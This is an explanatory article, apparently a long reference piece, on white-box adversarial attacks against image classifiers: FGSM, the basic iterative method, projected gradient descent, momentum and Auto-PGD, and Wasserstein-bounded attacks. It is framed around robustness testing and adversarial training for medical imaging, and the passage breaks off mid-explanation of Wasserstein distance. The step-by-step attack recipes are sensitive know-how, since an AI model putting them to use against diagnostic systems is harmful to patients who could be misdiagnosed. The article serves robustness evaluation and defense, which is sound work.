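# White-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers: the basic iterative method, projected gradient descent and Wasserstein attacks, and their use in testing and training medical imaging models

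## What is a white-box attack on an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of several categories, such as "pneumonia" or "healthy" for a chest X-ray. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model misclassify it. Often a person can't see the difference. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) write that attacks in medicine can lead to misdiagnosis and insurance fraud, but can also be used to assess how robust a diagnostic system is.

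### Images, classifiers and gradients

A computer stores a grayscale image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. In an 8-bit image, each number is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Researchers usually divide these values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1 and one gray level equals 1/255, or about 0.004. A grayscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 numbers, and a color image of the same size has three times as many.

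The classifier is a function that turns this list into one score for each category. These raw scores, called logits, can be any numbers. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 and serve as probabilities. The classifier's answer is the category with the highest probability. For example, if the logits for an X-ray are 2 for pneumonia and 0 for healthy, softmax gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and the answer is pneumonia. Carlini and Wagner (2016) give the usual notation in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

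A loss function measures how bad that answer is. The standard choice, cross-entropy loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct category. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the patient has pneumonia and about 2.1 if the patient is healthy.

Training and attacking both start from this loss, and they differ in what they change. In training, the images stay fixed. The gradient with respect to the weights shows which way to adjust each weight so that the loss falls. An attack holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, to find which way to adjust each pixel so that the loss rises. In the notation of the lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, with θ for the weights, x for the image, y for its correct label and δ for the change to the image:

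Training: choose θ to minimize L(θ, x, y)

Attack: choose δ to maximize L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ kept small

Backpropagation, which computes gradients in training, can also compute them for an image's pixels, so the attack needs no special tools. TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* shows the whole attack on a pretrained network, MobileNetV2.

### The threat model

No one can check a claim that a classifier resists attack unless the attacker's limits are defined. An attacker with no limits could swap the X-ray for another patient's or rewrite the model's weights. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask anyone proposing a defense to state a threat model: what the attacker knows, wants and may change. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

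White-box attackers have the most knowledge of the model. The definition from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), adds knowledge of the training data and any defenses in place to the definition above. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the model and at most can submit images and see the outputs, which is still enough for many attacks. The attacker can try many variations of an image to estimate which changes help, and NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes adversarial examples on a different model, often one trained for the purpose, and uses them against the target. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

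White-box testers assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model, even though few outsiders will ever hold the weights of a hospital's software and NIST describes black-box attacks as more practical. They do so partly because of Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design leaks out. Carlini and colleagues also point out that a model that withstands white-box attackers withstands black-box ones too, but the reverse does not hold. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box testing has become the most common kind in the field because it permits the strongest attacks.

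Worst-case testing is useful even when nobody intends harm. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attack searches for the failure directly, and if a strong search finds none, that is good evidence that none will occur by chance.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer, such as "benign mole" for a melanoma. The two are the same if the model has only two categories. Targeted attacks are harder when there are many categories, and some targets are harder than others, so Carlini and Wagner report separate results for the easiest target, the hardest target and one picked at random.

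What the attacker may change is usually a matter of size. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed, measured by a stated distance. Two distances dominate the literature:

L-infinity norm: the largest change made to any single pixel value, max |δᵢ|

L2 norm: the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The L-infinity and L2 norms rank changes very differently. Shifting every pixel of the 224 by 224 image by one gray level produces a change with an L-infinity norm of 1/255 and an L2 norm of 224/255, or 0.88. If a single pixel goes from black to white instead, both norms equal 1. The two changes are about the same size in L2, but the second is 255 times larger in L-infinity, so an L-infinity budget of 1/255 allows only the first.

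Neither norm matches human vision well, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best. Carlini and colleagues call norm-based threat models highly limited as a picture of real threats. They still defend using them, arguing that a model that fails against these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that a model will withstand realistic changes.

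*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) tests two models that answer questions about pictures, and its threat model is short but complete. The attacker aims to degrade the answers in any way (untargeted), knows the architecture, weights and gradients (white-box), and may alter only the image, within L-infinity budgets from 2/255 to 255/255.

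### Measuring accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the budget allows. Nobody can try every change to 50,176 pixels, so testers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, and an attack within the budget makes it misclassify 500 of those. Clean accuracy is 90%, and robust accuracy is at most 40%, because a better attack might also change the model's answers on some of the remaining 400.

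An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack overstates the model's robustness. Defensive distillation, for example, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on 100% of images.

Medical studies often report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, alongside or instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen image without it. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An attack can push AUC well below 0.5, even to 0, by lowering the scores of images with the disease and raising the scores of images without it.

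### How researchers found adversarial examples

NIST traces adversarial examples against linear spam filters back to 2004. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to find them for more complex models, and Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues did so independently. The second group coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and showed that deep image classifiers were vulnerable to them.

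Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label and searched for the change with the smallest L2 norm that would make the network give that label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they approximated the solution with a general-purpose optimizer, L-BFGS. The method worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. By contrast, when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, the network still classified about half of the digits correctly, even though a person could hardly read them.

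Some of the same images also fooled other networks, and larger changes made this more common. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of identical design on separate halves of the MNIST training images. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the adversarial examples made for the first, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged both the changes and the noise from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, these rates rose to 43% and 2.7%.

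Szegedy and colleagues suggested, as a possible explanation, that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Each pocket would be so improbable that it almost never appears in a test set, but there would be so many of them that nearly every image is close to one.

### The linearity explanation and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed something simpler. Consider a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "disease" and a negative one "healthy". To lower the total as much as possible within an L-infinity budget, the attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight and brightens each pixel that has a negative one, always by the full ε. Every pixel then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

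ε × (average size of a weight) × (number of pixels)

For a 224 by 224 image, a budget of one gray level and weights of average size 0.01, the score falls by 1/255 × 0.01 × 50,176, or about 1.97. No pixel changes by more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, but a score of +1 drops to −0.97. Under the usual logistic formula, the probability of disease falls from 73% to about 28%, which reverses the diagnosis.

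Random changes of the same size do almost nothing, because the effects of individual pixels mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01 and each pixel moves randomly up or down by one gray level, the typical shift is about 0.009, less than a two-hundredth of the shift the attacker produces. If the weights keep their size as the number of pixels increases, the attacker's shift grows in proportion to that number, while the random shift grows only with its square root.

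Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough. Designers favor components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Near any given image, the gradient of the loss then plays the part that the weights play in a linear model. This reasoning leads directly to the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

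Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" replaces each positive entry with +1, each negative entry with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. The attacker computes the gradient once, multiplies its signs by ε, adds the result to the image, and clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. If three pixels have gradients of 0.8, −0.002 and 0.1 and the budget is 1/255, the first and third go up by one gray level and the second goes down by one. The size of a nonzero gradient entry doesn't matter because an L-infinity budget limits each pixel separately, so changing one pixel by the full ε doesn't reduce how much the others can change. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

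In the best-known demonstration, GoogLeNet, a network for classifying photographs, labeled a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step of 0.007, about one gray level on that network's input scale, it labeled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On MNIST, FGSM with a much larger budget of 0.25 raised one deep network's error rate to 89.4%. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them easily after such a change.

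The linear account could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If different networks learn roughly the same linear function from similar data, a change that fools one should fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by giving adversarial examples made for a deep network to two simpler models. On images that both the deep network and the simpler model misclassified, a linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and a radial basis function network, which is strongly nonlinear, did so 54.3% of the time. They concluded that linear behavior accounts for a significant part of the shared mistakes, but not all of them. Later researchers have also looked for causes in the training data.

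FGSM finds the worst change that an L-infinity budget allows if the model is linear. For a deep network, it only approximates that change, because the gradient at the original image may no longer give the best direction once the pixel values have changed. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) address this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each one.

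Whichever method produces them, the altered images have two uses. A tester counts how many of them the model gets wrong. A developer can add them, with their correct labels, to the images on which the model trains, which is the idea behind adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote both uses as a single problem:

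min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is training against it. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a simple version of this training with FGSM on MNIST, and their network's error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

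## How do the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent find an adversarial image?

BIM and PGD both move the image back inside the budget whenever a small step takes it outside. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a 20-step attack takes about 20 times as much computation as FGSM.

### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced BIM as a simple extension of FGSM. The attack starts from the original image and repeats one update:

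x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size. Clipping keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the range that an image file can hold. On a scale from 0 to 255 with ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and one that starts at 250 must stay between 242 and the maximum of 255.

Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one gray level per step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget ε of 8 and 20 steps for a budget of 16. This rule of thumb gives pixels enough steps to reach the edge of the budget without requiring too much computation. With a budget of 8, for example, a pixel can take one of its ten steps in the opposite direction and still end up 8 levels from where it started.

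They also tried a targeted version, which lowers the loss for the category to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the original image. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where an untargeted attack may only change the predicted category from one breed of sled dog to another.

In a test of all three attacks on 50,000 ImageNet images, FGSM roughly halved the accuracy of a network called Inception v3 at a budget of 2 gray levels, but larger budgets, up to 32, hardly improved on that. BIM did better than FGSM at budgets below 48, and the least-likely-class attack made the network misclassify most images even at small budgets. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, so at large budgets it mostly obscures the picture with noise, while the iterative attacks make finer changes that leave the picture recognizable.

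### Printed and photographed images

Finer changes turned out to be more fragile. Kurakin and colleagues printed original and attacked images on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone under ordinary indoor light, cropped the pictures out automatically and gave them back to the network. They called the share of successful adversarial images that the network then classified correctly the destruction rate. Each experiment began with 102 images. In one set of experiments they chose the images at random. In another they kept only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack and misclassified afterward with at least 80% confidence. With a budget of 16 gray levels, they found:

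| Attack | Accuracy on attacked files, random images | Accuracy on photos of them | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, preselected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Printing and photographing the images reversed the order of the attacks. The least-likely-class attack was almost perfect on the files but the weakest of the three on the photos. Preselection made the iterative attacks less likely to survive, although it should have favored the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that an iterative attack reaches high confidence by fitting many pixels to one another precisely, and that printing and photographing disrupt this fit. Blur, noise and JPEG compression had a similar effect and destroyed up to 80–90% of the iterative attacks' successes,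 while changes in brightness and contrast destroyed far fewer.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) later repeated the experiment and found that printing removed the effect of ordinary FGSM and PGD changes, so the network classified the photos correctly. Both attacks worked again, often reducing accuracy to zero, when the researchers computed the loss from the network's predictions on the photographed images. An attack that doesn't account for how an image changes before it reaches the classifier may therefore fail even if the attacker knows every weight.

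### Projected gradient descent

Mathematicians used projected gradient descent for optimization under constraints long before anyone attacked a neural network with it. Mądry and colleagues applied it to the inner maximization in their min-max problem, the search for the allowed change with the highest loss. For an L-infinity budget, the attack goes as follows:

1. Add to each pixel a random number between −ε and ε.
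2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current image.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
4. Project: if the image has left the allowed set, replace it with the nearest image inside the set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If computing time allows, start again from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

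In a formula, with Π for the projection, steps 2 to 4 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

For MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.3, they used 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories, they used a budget of 8 gray levels and steps of 2 levels. They took 7 steps in training and up to 20 in testing.

### Why the step uses the sign of the gradient

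The name "gradient descent" suggests a step along the gradient itself (uphill in this case, since the attacker wants a higher loss). The sign appears because of the way the L-infinity norm measures distance. Write g for the gradient at the current image and v for the step. For a small step, the loss rises by approximately

g · v = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₙvₙ

The attacker looks for the v that makes this sum as large as possible, where the length of v can be at most the step length α. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) states the rule in this general form. The best v depends on the norm used to measure its length.

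Under the L-infinity norm, the limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker maximizes each term gᵢvᵢ by giving vᵢ the full size α and the sign of gᵢ. The resulting step, v = α · sign(g), is the FGSM step with α in place of ε. It raises the loss by about α times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

Under the L2 norm, the pixels share one allowance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g · v is at most the L2 norm of g times the L2 norm of v, and it reaches this limit when v points the same way as g. The best step is therefore

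v = α · g / ‖g‖₂

where ‖g‖₂ is the L2 norm of the gradient. If three pixels have gradients of 0.8, −0.002 and 0.1, an L2 step of length 1 moves them by 0.992, −0.002 and 0.124, so nearly all of the change goes to the first pixel.

Both versions discard the overall size of the gradient, which can be tiny when a network is very confident. Wong and colleagues note that plain gradient steps are typically too small to be useful. In *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023), a seven-step attack under an L-infinity budget left a model with a robust accuracy of 43.2% when it used the sign and 44.65% when it used the raw gradient, so the sign made the attack slightly stronger. A redesigned raw-gradient method in the same paper was stronger than both.

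The projection also depends on the norm. For an L-infinity budget, the nearest allowed image is the one in which every excessive change shrinks to ε and all other changes stay as they are. For an L2 budget, the attacker shrinks the whole change by the same factor:

L-infinity: δᵢ becomes min(ε, max(−ε, δᵢ))

L2: if ‖δ‖₂ > ε, δ becomes ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂

A change of 0.3 to one pixel and 0.4 to another has an L2 norm of 0.5. If the budget is 0.25, the L-infinity projection reduces the change to (0.25, 0.25), while the L2 projection halves it to (0.15, 0.20), which keeps its direction. In both cases the attacker must also clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1. This clipping never pushes an image outside the budget, because the original pixel values lie in that range.

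### How BIM and PGD differ

PGD with an L-infinity budget is the same as BIM if it starts from the original image, because both methods take the same sign step and BIM's clipping is the projection for that budget. PGD as Mądry and colleagues ran it starts from a random point and can restart from others, while BIM always starts from the original image and so gives the same result every time. PGD also works with any allowed set for which the projection can be computed, including one defined by an L2 or Wasserstein budget.

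Authors use the names BIM and PGD loosely. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tables of data, lists projection as a second feature that BIM lacks, although Kurakin and colleagues clipped after every step. Wong and colleagues write that PGD was originally called BIM, and allow it to start at the original image or a random point. So do Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues start PGD from the original image, as do Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. Users of CleverHans, a software library of attacks, can switch the random start on or off, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). Other papers call BIM "iterative FGSM"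 or I-FGSM. A reader comparing two PGD results therefore has to check the starting point, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts.

### A two-pixel example

An image with only two pixels shows what a random start can do. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1. Call the changes a and b, and suppose that together they change the loss by

L(a, b) = a + b − 20ab

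and that the classifier's label flips when L exceeds 0.1. The gradient is (1 − 20b, 1 − 20a), so the best direction for each pixel depends on the other. Brightening one pixel raises the loss only while the change to the other is below 0.05.

FGSM computes the gradient at the original image, where it is (1, 1), and moves both pixels up by the full 0.1. At (0.1, 0.1) the loss change is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0, so the attack has achieved nothing. BIM and PGD, both with a step of 0.02, go as follows, with PGD starting from the random point (0.02, −0.04):

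| Step | BIM: (a, b) | BIM: L | PGD: (a, b) | PGD: L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.02, −0.04) | −0.004 |
| 1 | (0.02, 0.02) | 0.032 | (0.04, −0.02) | 0.036 |
| 2 | (0.04, 0.04) | 0.048 | (0.06, 0) | 0.060 |
| 3 | (0.06, 0.06) | 0.048 | (0.08, −0.02) | 0.092 |
| 4 | (0.04, 0.04) | 0.048 | (0.10, −0.04) | 0.140 |
| 5 | (0.06, 0.06) | 0.048 | (0.10, −0.06) | 0.160 |
| 6 | (0.04, 0.04) | 0.048 | (0.10, −0.08) | 0.180 |
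| 7 | (0.06, 0.06) | 0.048 | (0.10, −0.10) | 0.200 |

BIM stops making progress after two steps. At (0.04, 0.04) both gradients are positive and at (0.06, 0.06) both are negative, so it moves back and forth between the two points forever. A different step size would not help, because the pixels start with equal changes and equal gradients. Their changes therefore stay equal, and L is never more than 0.05 when a = b.

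PGD's starting point breaks the tie. After two steps, a is above 0.05 and b is below it, so the gradient for b turns negative while the gradient for a stays positive, and the pixels move apart. The label flips at the fourth step. At the fifth, the projection begins to hold a at 0.1. By the seventh, the attack has reached (0.1, −0.1), where L is 0.2, the highest value the budget allows. The opposite corner, (−0.1, 0.1), gives the same value.

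Even in this example, a random start doesn't guarantee success. With this step size, about one starting point in ten leads to the same kind of oscillation, because both pixels cross 0.05 at the same step. Two independent random starts would both fail less than 1% of the time, so restarting the attack from a new random point makes success more likely.

The symmetry is contrived, because two pixels in a real image almost never have exactly equal gradients. BIM would normally drift off the diagonal even without a random start. On real networks, the random start often makes little difference. In the seven-step comparison from *Rethinking PGD Attack*, robust accuracy under PGD was 43.2% from a random start and 43.27% from the original image.

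PGD can also oscillate on real networks. Doldo and colleagues ran PGD with a fixed step for up to 1,000 steps on each image, against 12 models trained to resist attack. When an attack failed, it often ended in a loop. In one run on a CIFAR-10 model, PGD was alternating between two images after 845 steps. Since the next step depends only on the current image, an attack that returns to an earlier image will repeat itself and can never succeed. Stopping at that point left robust accuracy unchanged and saved about 90% of the steps on four of the five ImageNet models. The loops they saw all lay on the edge of the budget, unlike the loop in the two-pixel example. They suspect this is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional box lies close to its surface.

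### Do different starting points lead to the same loss?

In the two-pixel example, the final loss depends heavily on where the attack starts. If deep networks behaved that way, a PGD test would be hard to trust, because another random start might find a much higher loss. Mądry and colleagues therefore examined how much the starting point matters. For each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the L-infinity budget until the loss stopped rising. They did this on normally trained networks and on networks trained against PGD.

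For each image and network, the runs' final losses fell in a narrow range, with no outliers. But the end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the directions to them were nearly perpendicular. The loss dipped in the middle of the line between two end points, though it stayed well above the loss at a random point. So the loss had many separate peaks, and those that PGD found were nearly equal in height.

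Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no first-order attack will find significantly higher peaks in the loss than PGD does. A first-order attack uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the conjecture is right, PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, and a network that withstands it would withstand every first-order attack.

Their experiment supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it. They acknowledge that there may be isolated peaks with a much higher loss that PGD never finds. For example, 100,000 random starts would probably miss a peak that takes up a billionth of the allowed volume. The evidence also comes from only a handful of small images, a few networks and one loss function, cross-entropy. The conjecture covers only attacks that use gradients, so even if it is true, an attack that searches in some other way could still succeed.

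Later authors sometimes state Mądry and colleagues' argument more strongly. Fox and colleagues, for example, summarize it as the claim that PGD is "capable of finding the worst-case perturbation" within the threat model. Mądry and colleagues compared PGD with other first-order attacks, not with the true worst case, which nobody knows how to compute for a large network.

Attacks that reach similar losses can still differ in whether they change the label. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist PGD, 40 steps from one random start reduced accuracy to 93.2%. With 20 random starts per image, accuracy fell to 90.4%. So for almost 3% of the test images, the first start failed and a later one succeeded. If an image is close to the point where the label flips, a small difference in loss is enough to decide the result.

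Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The average loss leveled off before the last step, which shows that the attacks had stopped improving and suggests that 20 steps were enough. But the curves looked much the same for two adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies, so a flat loss curve is weak evidence of how robust a network is. The number of steps the attack needed to change the label distinguished the two networks better.

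### Step size, number of steps and restarts

The number of steps times the step size limits how far each pixel can move. If this product is smaller than the budget, part of the budget goes unused. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports such a case, in which PGD was weaker than FGSM against classifiers of cybersecurity data. With ten steps of 0.01, PGD could change a value by at most 0.1, while the budgets went up to 0.3. FGSM used the full budget in a single step. PGD grew stronger as the step size increased, and it overtook FGSM at a step size of about 0.05. The original settings had therefore made the models look more robust than they were.

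A random start can increase the distance a pixel has to move, since the pixel may begin at one edge of the budget when its best value is at the other. In the MNIST experiments the two edges were 0.6 apart, and 40 steps of 0.01 cover only 0.4. When Mądry and colleagues raised the number of steps to 100, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 91.8% with one start and from 90.4% to 89.3% with 20 starts.

Steps can also be too large. An attack with a fixed step size can't settle on a point that lies between two steps, and it may jump back and forth across a peak, as BIM does in the two-pixel example. The best step size depends heavily on the model, according to *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), which also describes a schedule that shrinks the step from 2ε to zero during the attack. A common step size is a quarter of the budget. Doldo and colleagues used it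 because it gave fairly good results, though it was not the best for every model they tested.

Most successful attacks need few steps. With a step of ε/4 and a budget of 4/255, Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps per image to fool an undefended ImageNet network. For models trained to resist attack, the median was also two or three among the images on which PGD succeeded. Some images were misclassified only after many more steps, so careful testers set a limit of 1,000 or more. A ten-step attack may find nearly all the possible adversarial images for a normally trained hospital classifier, but it may not for a model that its developers present as robust.

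One start is often enough to tell which of two models is more robust, but a claim that a model is right on 90% of attacked images needs more starts. Restarts can only lower the measured robust accuracy, because an image counts as robust only if it withstands every run, but they tend to lower it for all models together. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares two designs of image model under PGD. Three random starts per image raised the attack's success rate on all four datasets, but the same design remained more vulnerable. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), ten-step attacks with one start and with five ranked 20 models almost identically, with a rank correlation above 0.97.

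### Momentum

BIM and PGD forget each gradient as soon as they have used it. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running total g of past gradients and took the sign of that instead:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by this sum gives every step's gradient equal weight. The factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. At μ = 0 the method is BIM, and at μ = 1, the value that worked best, no gradient fades at all. Because one unusual gradient can't easily outweigh the total, the direction changes less from step to step, and the attack is less likely to get stuck on a minor peak. (It would not rescue BIM in the two-pixel example, where both pixels would build up the same total.)

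Against the network whose gradients it uses, momentum adds almost nothing, because BIM already succeeds nearly every time. The benefit lies in transfer attacks. Dong, Liao and colleagues made adversarial examples for Inception v3 with a budget of 16 gray levels and ten steps, and then tried them on another network, Inception v4:

| Attack | Success against Inception v3 (white-box) | Success against Inception v4 (transfer) |
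|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% |
| BIM | 100% | 22.8% |
| BIM with momentum | 100% | 48.8% |

BIM transfers worse than FGSM, although it is much stronger against the network it attacks, and it transfers even worse with more steps. The researchers compare this to overfitting because BIM finds weaknesses peculiar to one network, and they say momentum steers it toward weaknesses that several networks share.

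### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD, a variant of PGD that doesn't require the user to choose a step size. They argue that a fixed step size is rarely the best choice, and that standard PGD ignores how many steps remain and doesn't adjust when the loss stops rising. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the budget, to explore the allowed set, then shortens them to refine what it has found. The user sets only the total number of steps.

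Each update mixes an ordinary PGD step with a little momentum. If z is the point that ordinary PGD would reach from xₖ, then

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + 0.75 · (z − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

Auto-PGD halves its step size at fixed checkpoints if either of two conditions holds. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The first condition is that the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the updates since the previous checkpoint. The second is that the highest loss so far has not increased since the previous checkpoint and the step size did not change there. Halving the step in this second case breaks the kind of loop that ordinary PGD gets stuck in. After each halving, Auto-PGD resumes from the point with the highest loss so far.

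Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD found a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was modest, with a mean robust accuracy of 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the best single version of PGD, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

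Changing the loss function made a bigger difference. Average robust accuracy fell to 50.42% when the same version of PGD maximized the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct logit, a loss that Carlini and Wagner had used. This is still a first-order attack, and it finds failures that PGD with cross-entropy misses. A model that does well against one form of PGD may therefore do badly against other first-order attacks.

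Doldo and colleagues dispute that Auto-PGD is generally stronger. They compared it with fixed-step PGD on seven CIFAR models, using cross-entropy loss for both attacks and up to 500 steps per image. Fixed-step PGD found the lower robust accuracy on five of the seven models, and on four of those the gap was between 7 and 12 percentage points. Gaps that large are hard to reconcile with Croce and Hein's averages, though differences in implementation or settings may explain part of them. A tester can avoid choosing between the attacks by following Doldo and colleagues' suggestion to run the faster fixed-step attack first and use slower ones only on the images the model still classifies correctly.

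## How does an attack limited by Wasserstein distance work?

The L-infinity and L2 norms compare images pixel by pixel, regardless of where the pixels lie. If a picture shifts one pixel to the right, a person sees no difference, but the pixels along every edge change, often by a lot. Wasserstein distance measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one picture into another. Wong and colleagues proposed it as a limit on attackers partly because small shifts, rotations and distortions change an image only slightly by this measure. The attacker still runs PGD, but projects onto the set of images within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the original.

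### Measuring the distance between two images

To compare two images, first divide every pixel value by the sum of all the values in its image. The results add up to 1, and each one is a pixel's share of the total brightness, or its mass. A transport plan Π is a table whose entry Πᵢⱼ is the mass that moves from pixel i to pixel j. A cost matrix C gives the price Cᵢⱼ of moving one unit of mass from i to j. Wong and colleagues used the straight-line distance in pixels, so mass that stays where it is costs nothing. The Wasserstein distance between images x and z is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one into the other:

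W(x, z) = min over Π of Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

No entry of Π can be negative. Row i must add up to xᵢ, the mass that pixel i starts with, and column j must add up to zⱼ, the mass that pixel j ends up with. The images within distance ε of the original form the Wasserstein ball of radius ε. With a radius of 0.1, the attacker can move 10% of the mass by one pixel, or 5% by two.

A strip of six pixels shows how this differs from the L-infinity norm. The first three pixels each hold a third of the mass, and the other three are black:

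| Image | Mass of each pixel | Wasserstein distance from original | L-infinity distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted right by one pixel | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Spread evenly | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 1.5 | 1/6 |

The shift moves three portions of 1/3 by one pixel each, so mass times distance totals 3 × 1/3 × 1 = 1. To spread the mass evenly, each of the first three pixels keeps half of its mass and sends the other 1/6 three pixels to the right, for a total of 3 × 1/6 × 3 = 1.5.

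A formula that Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, give for the one-dimensional case confirms that no cheaper plan exists:

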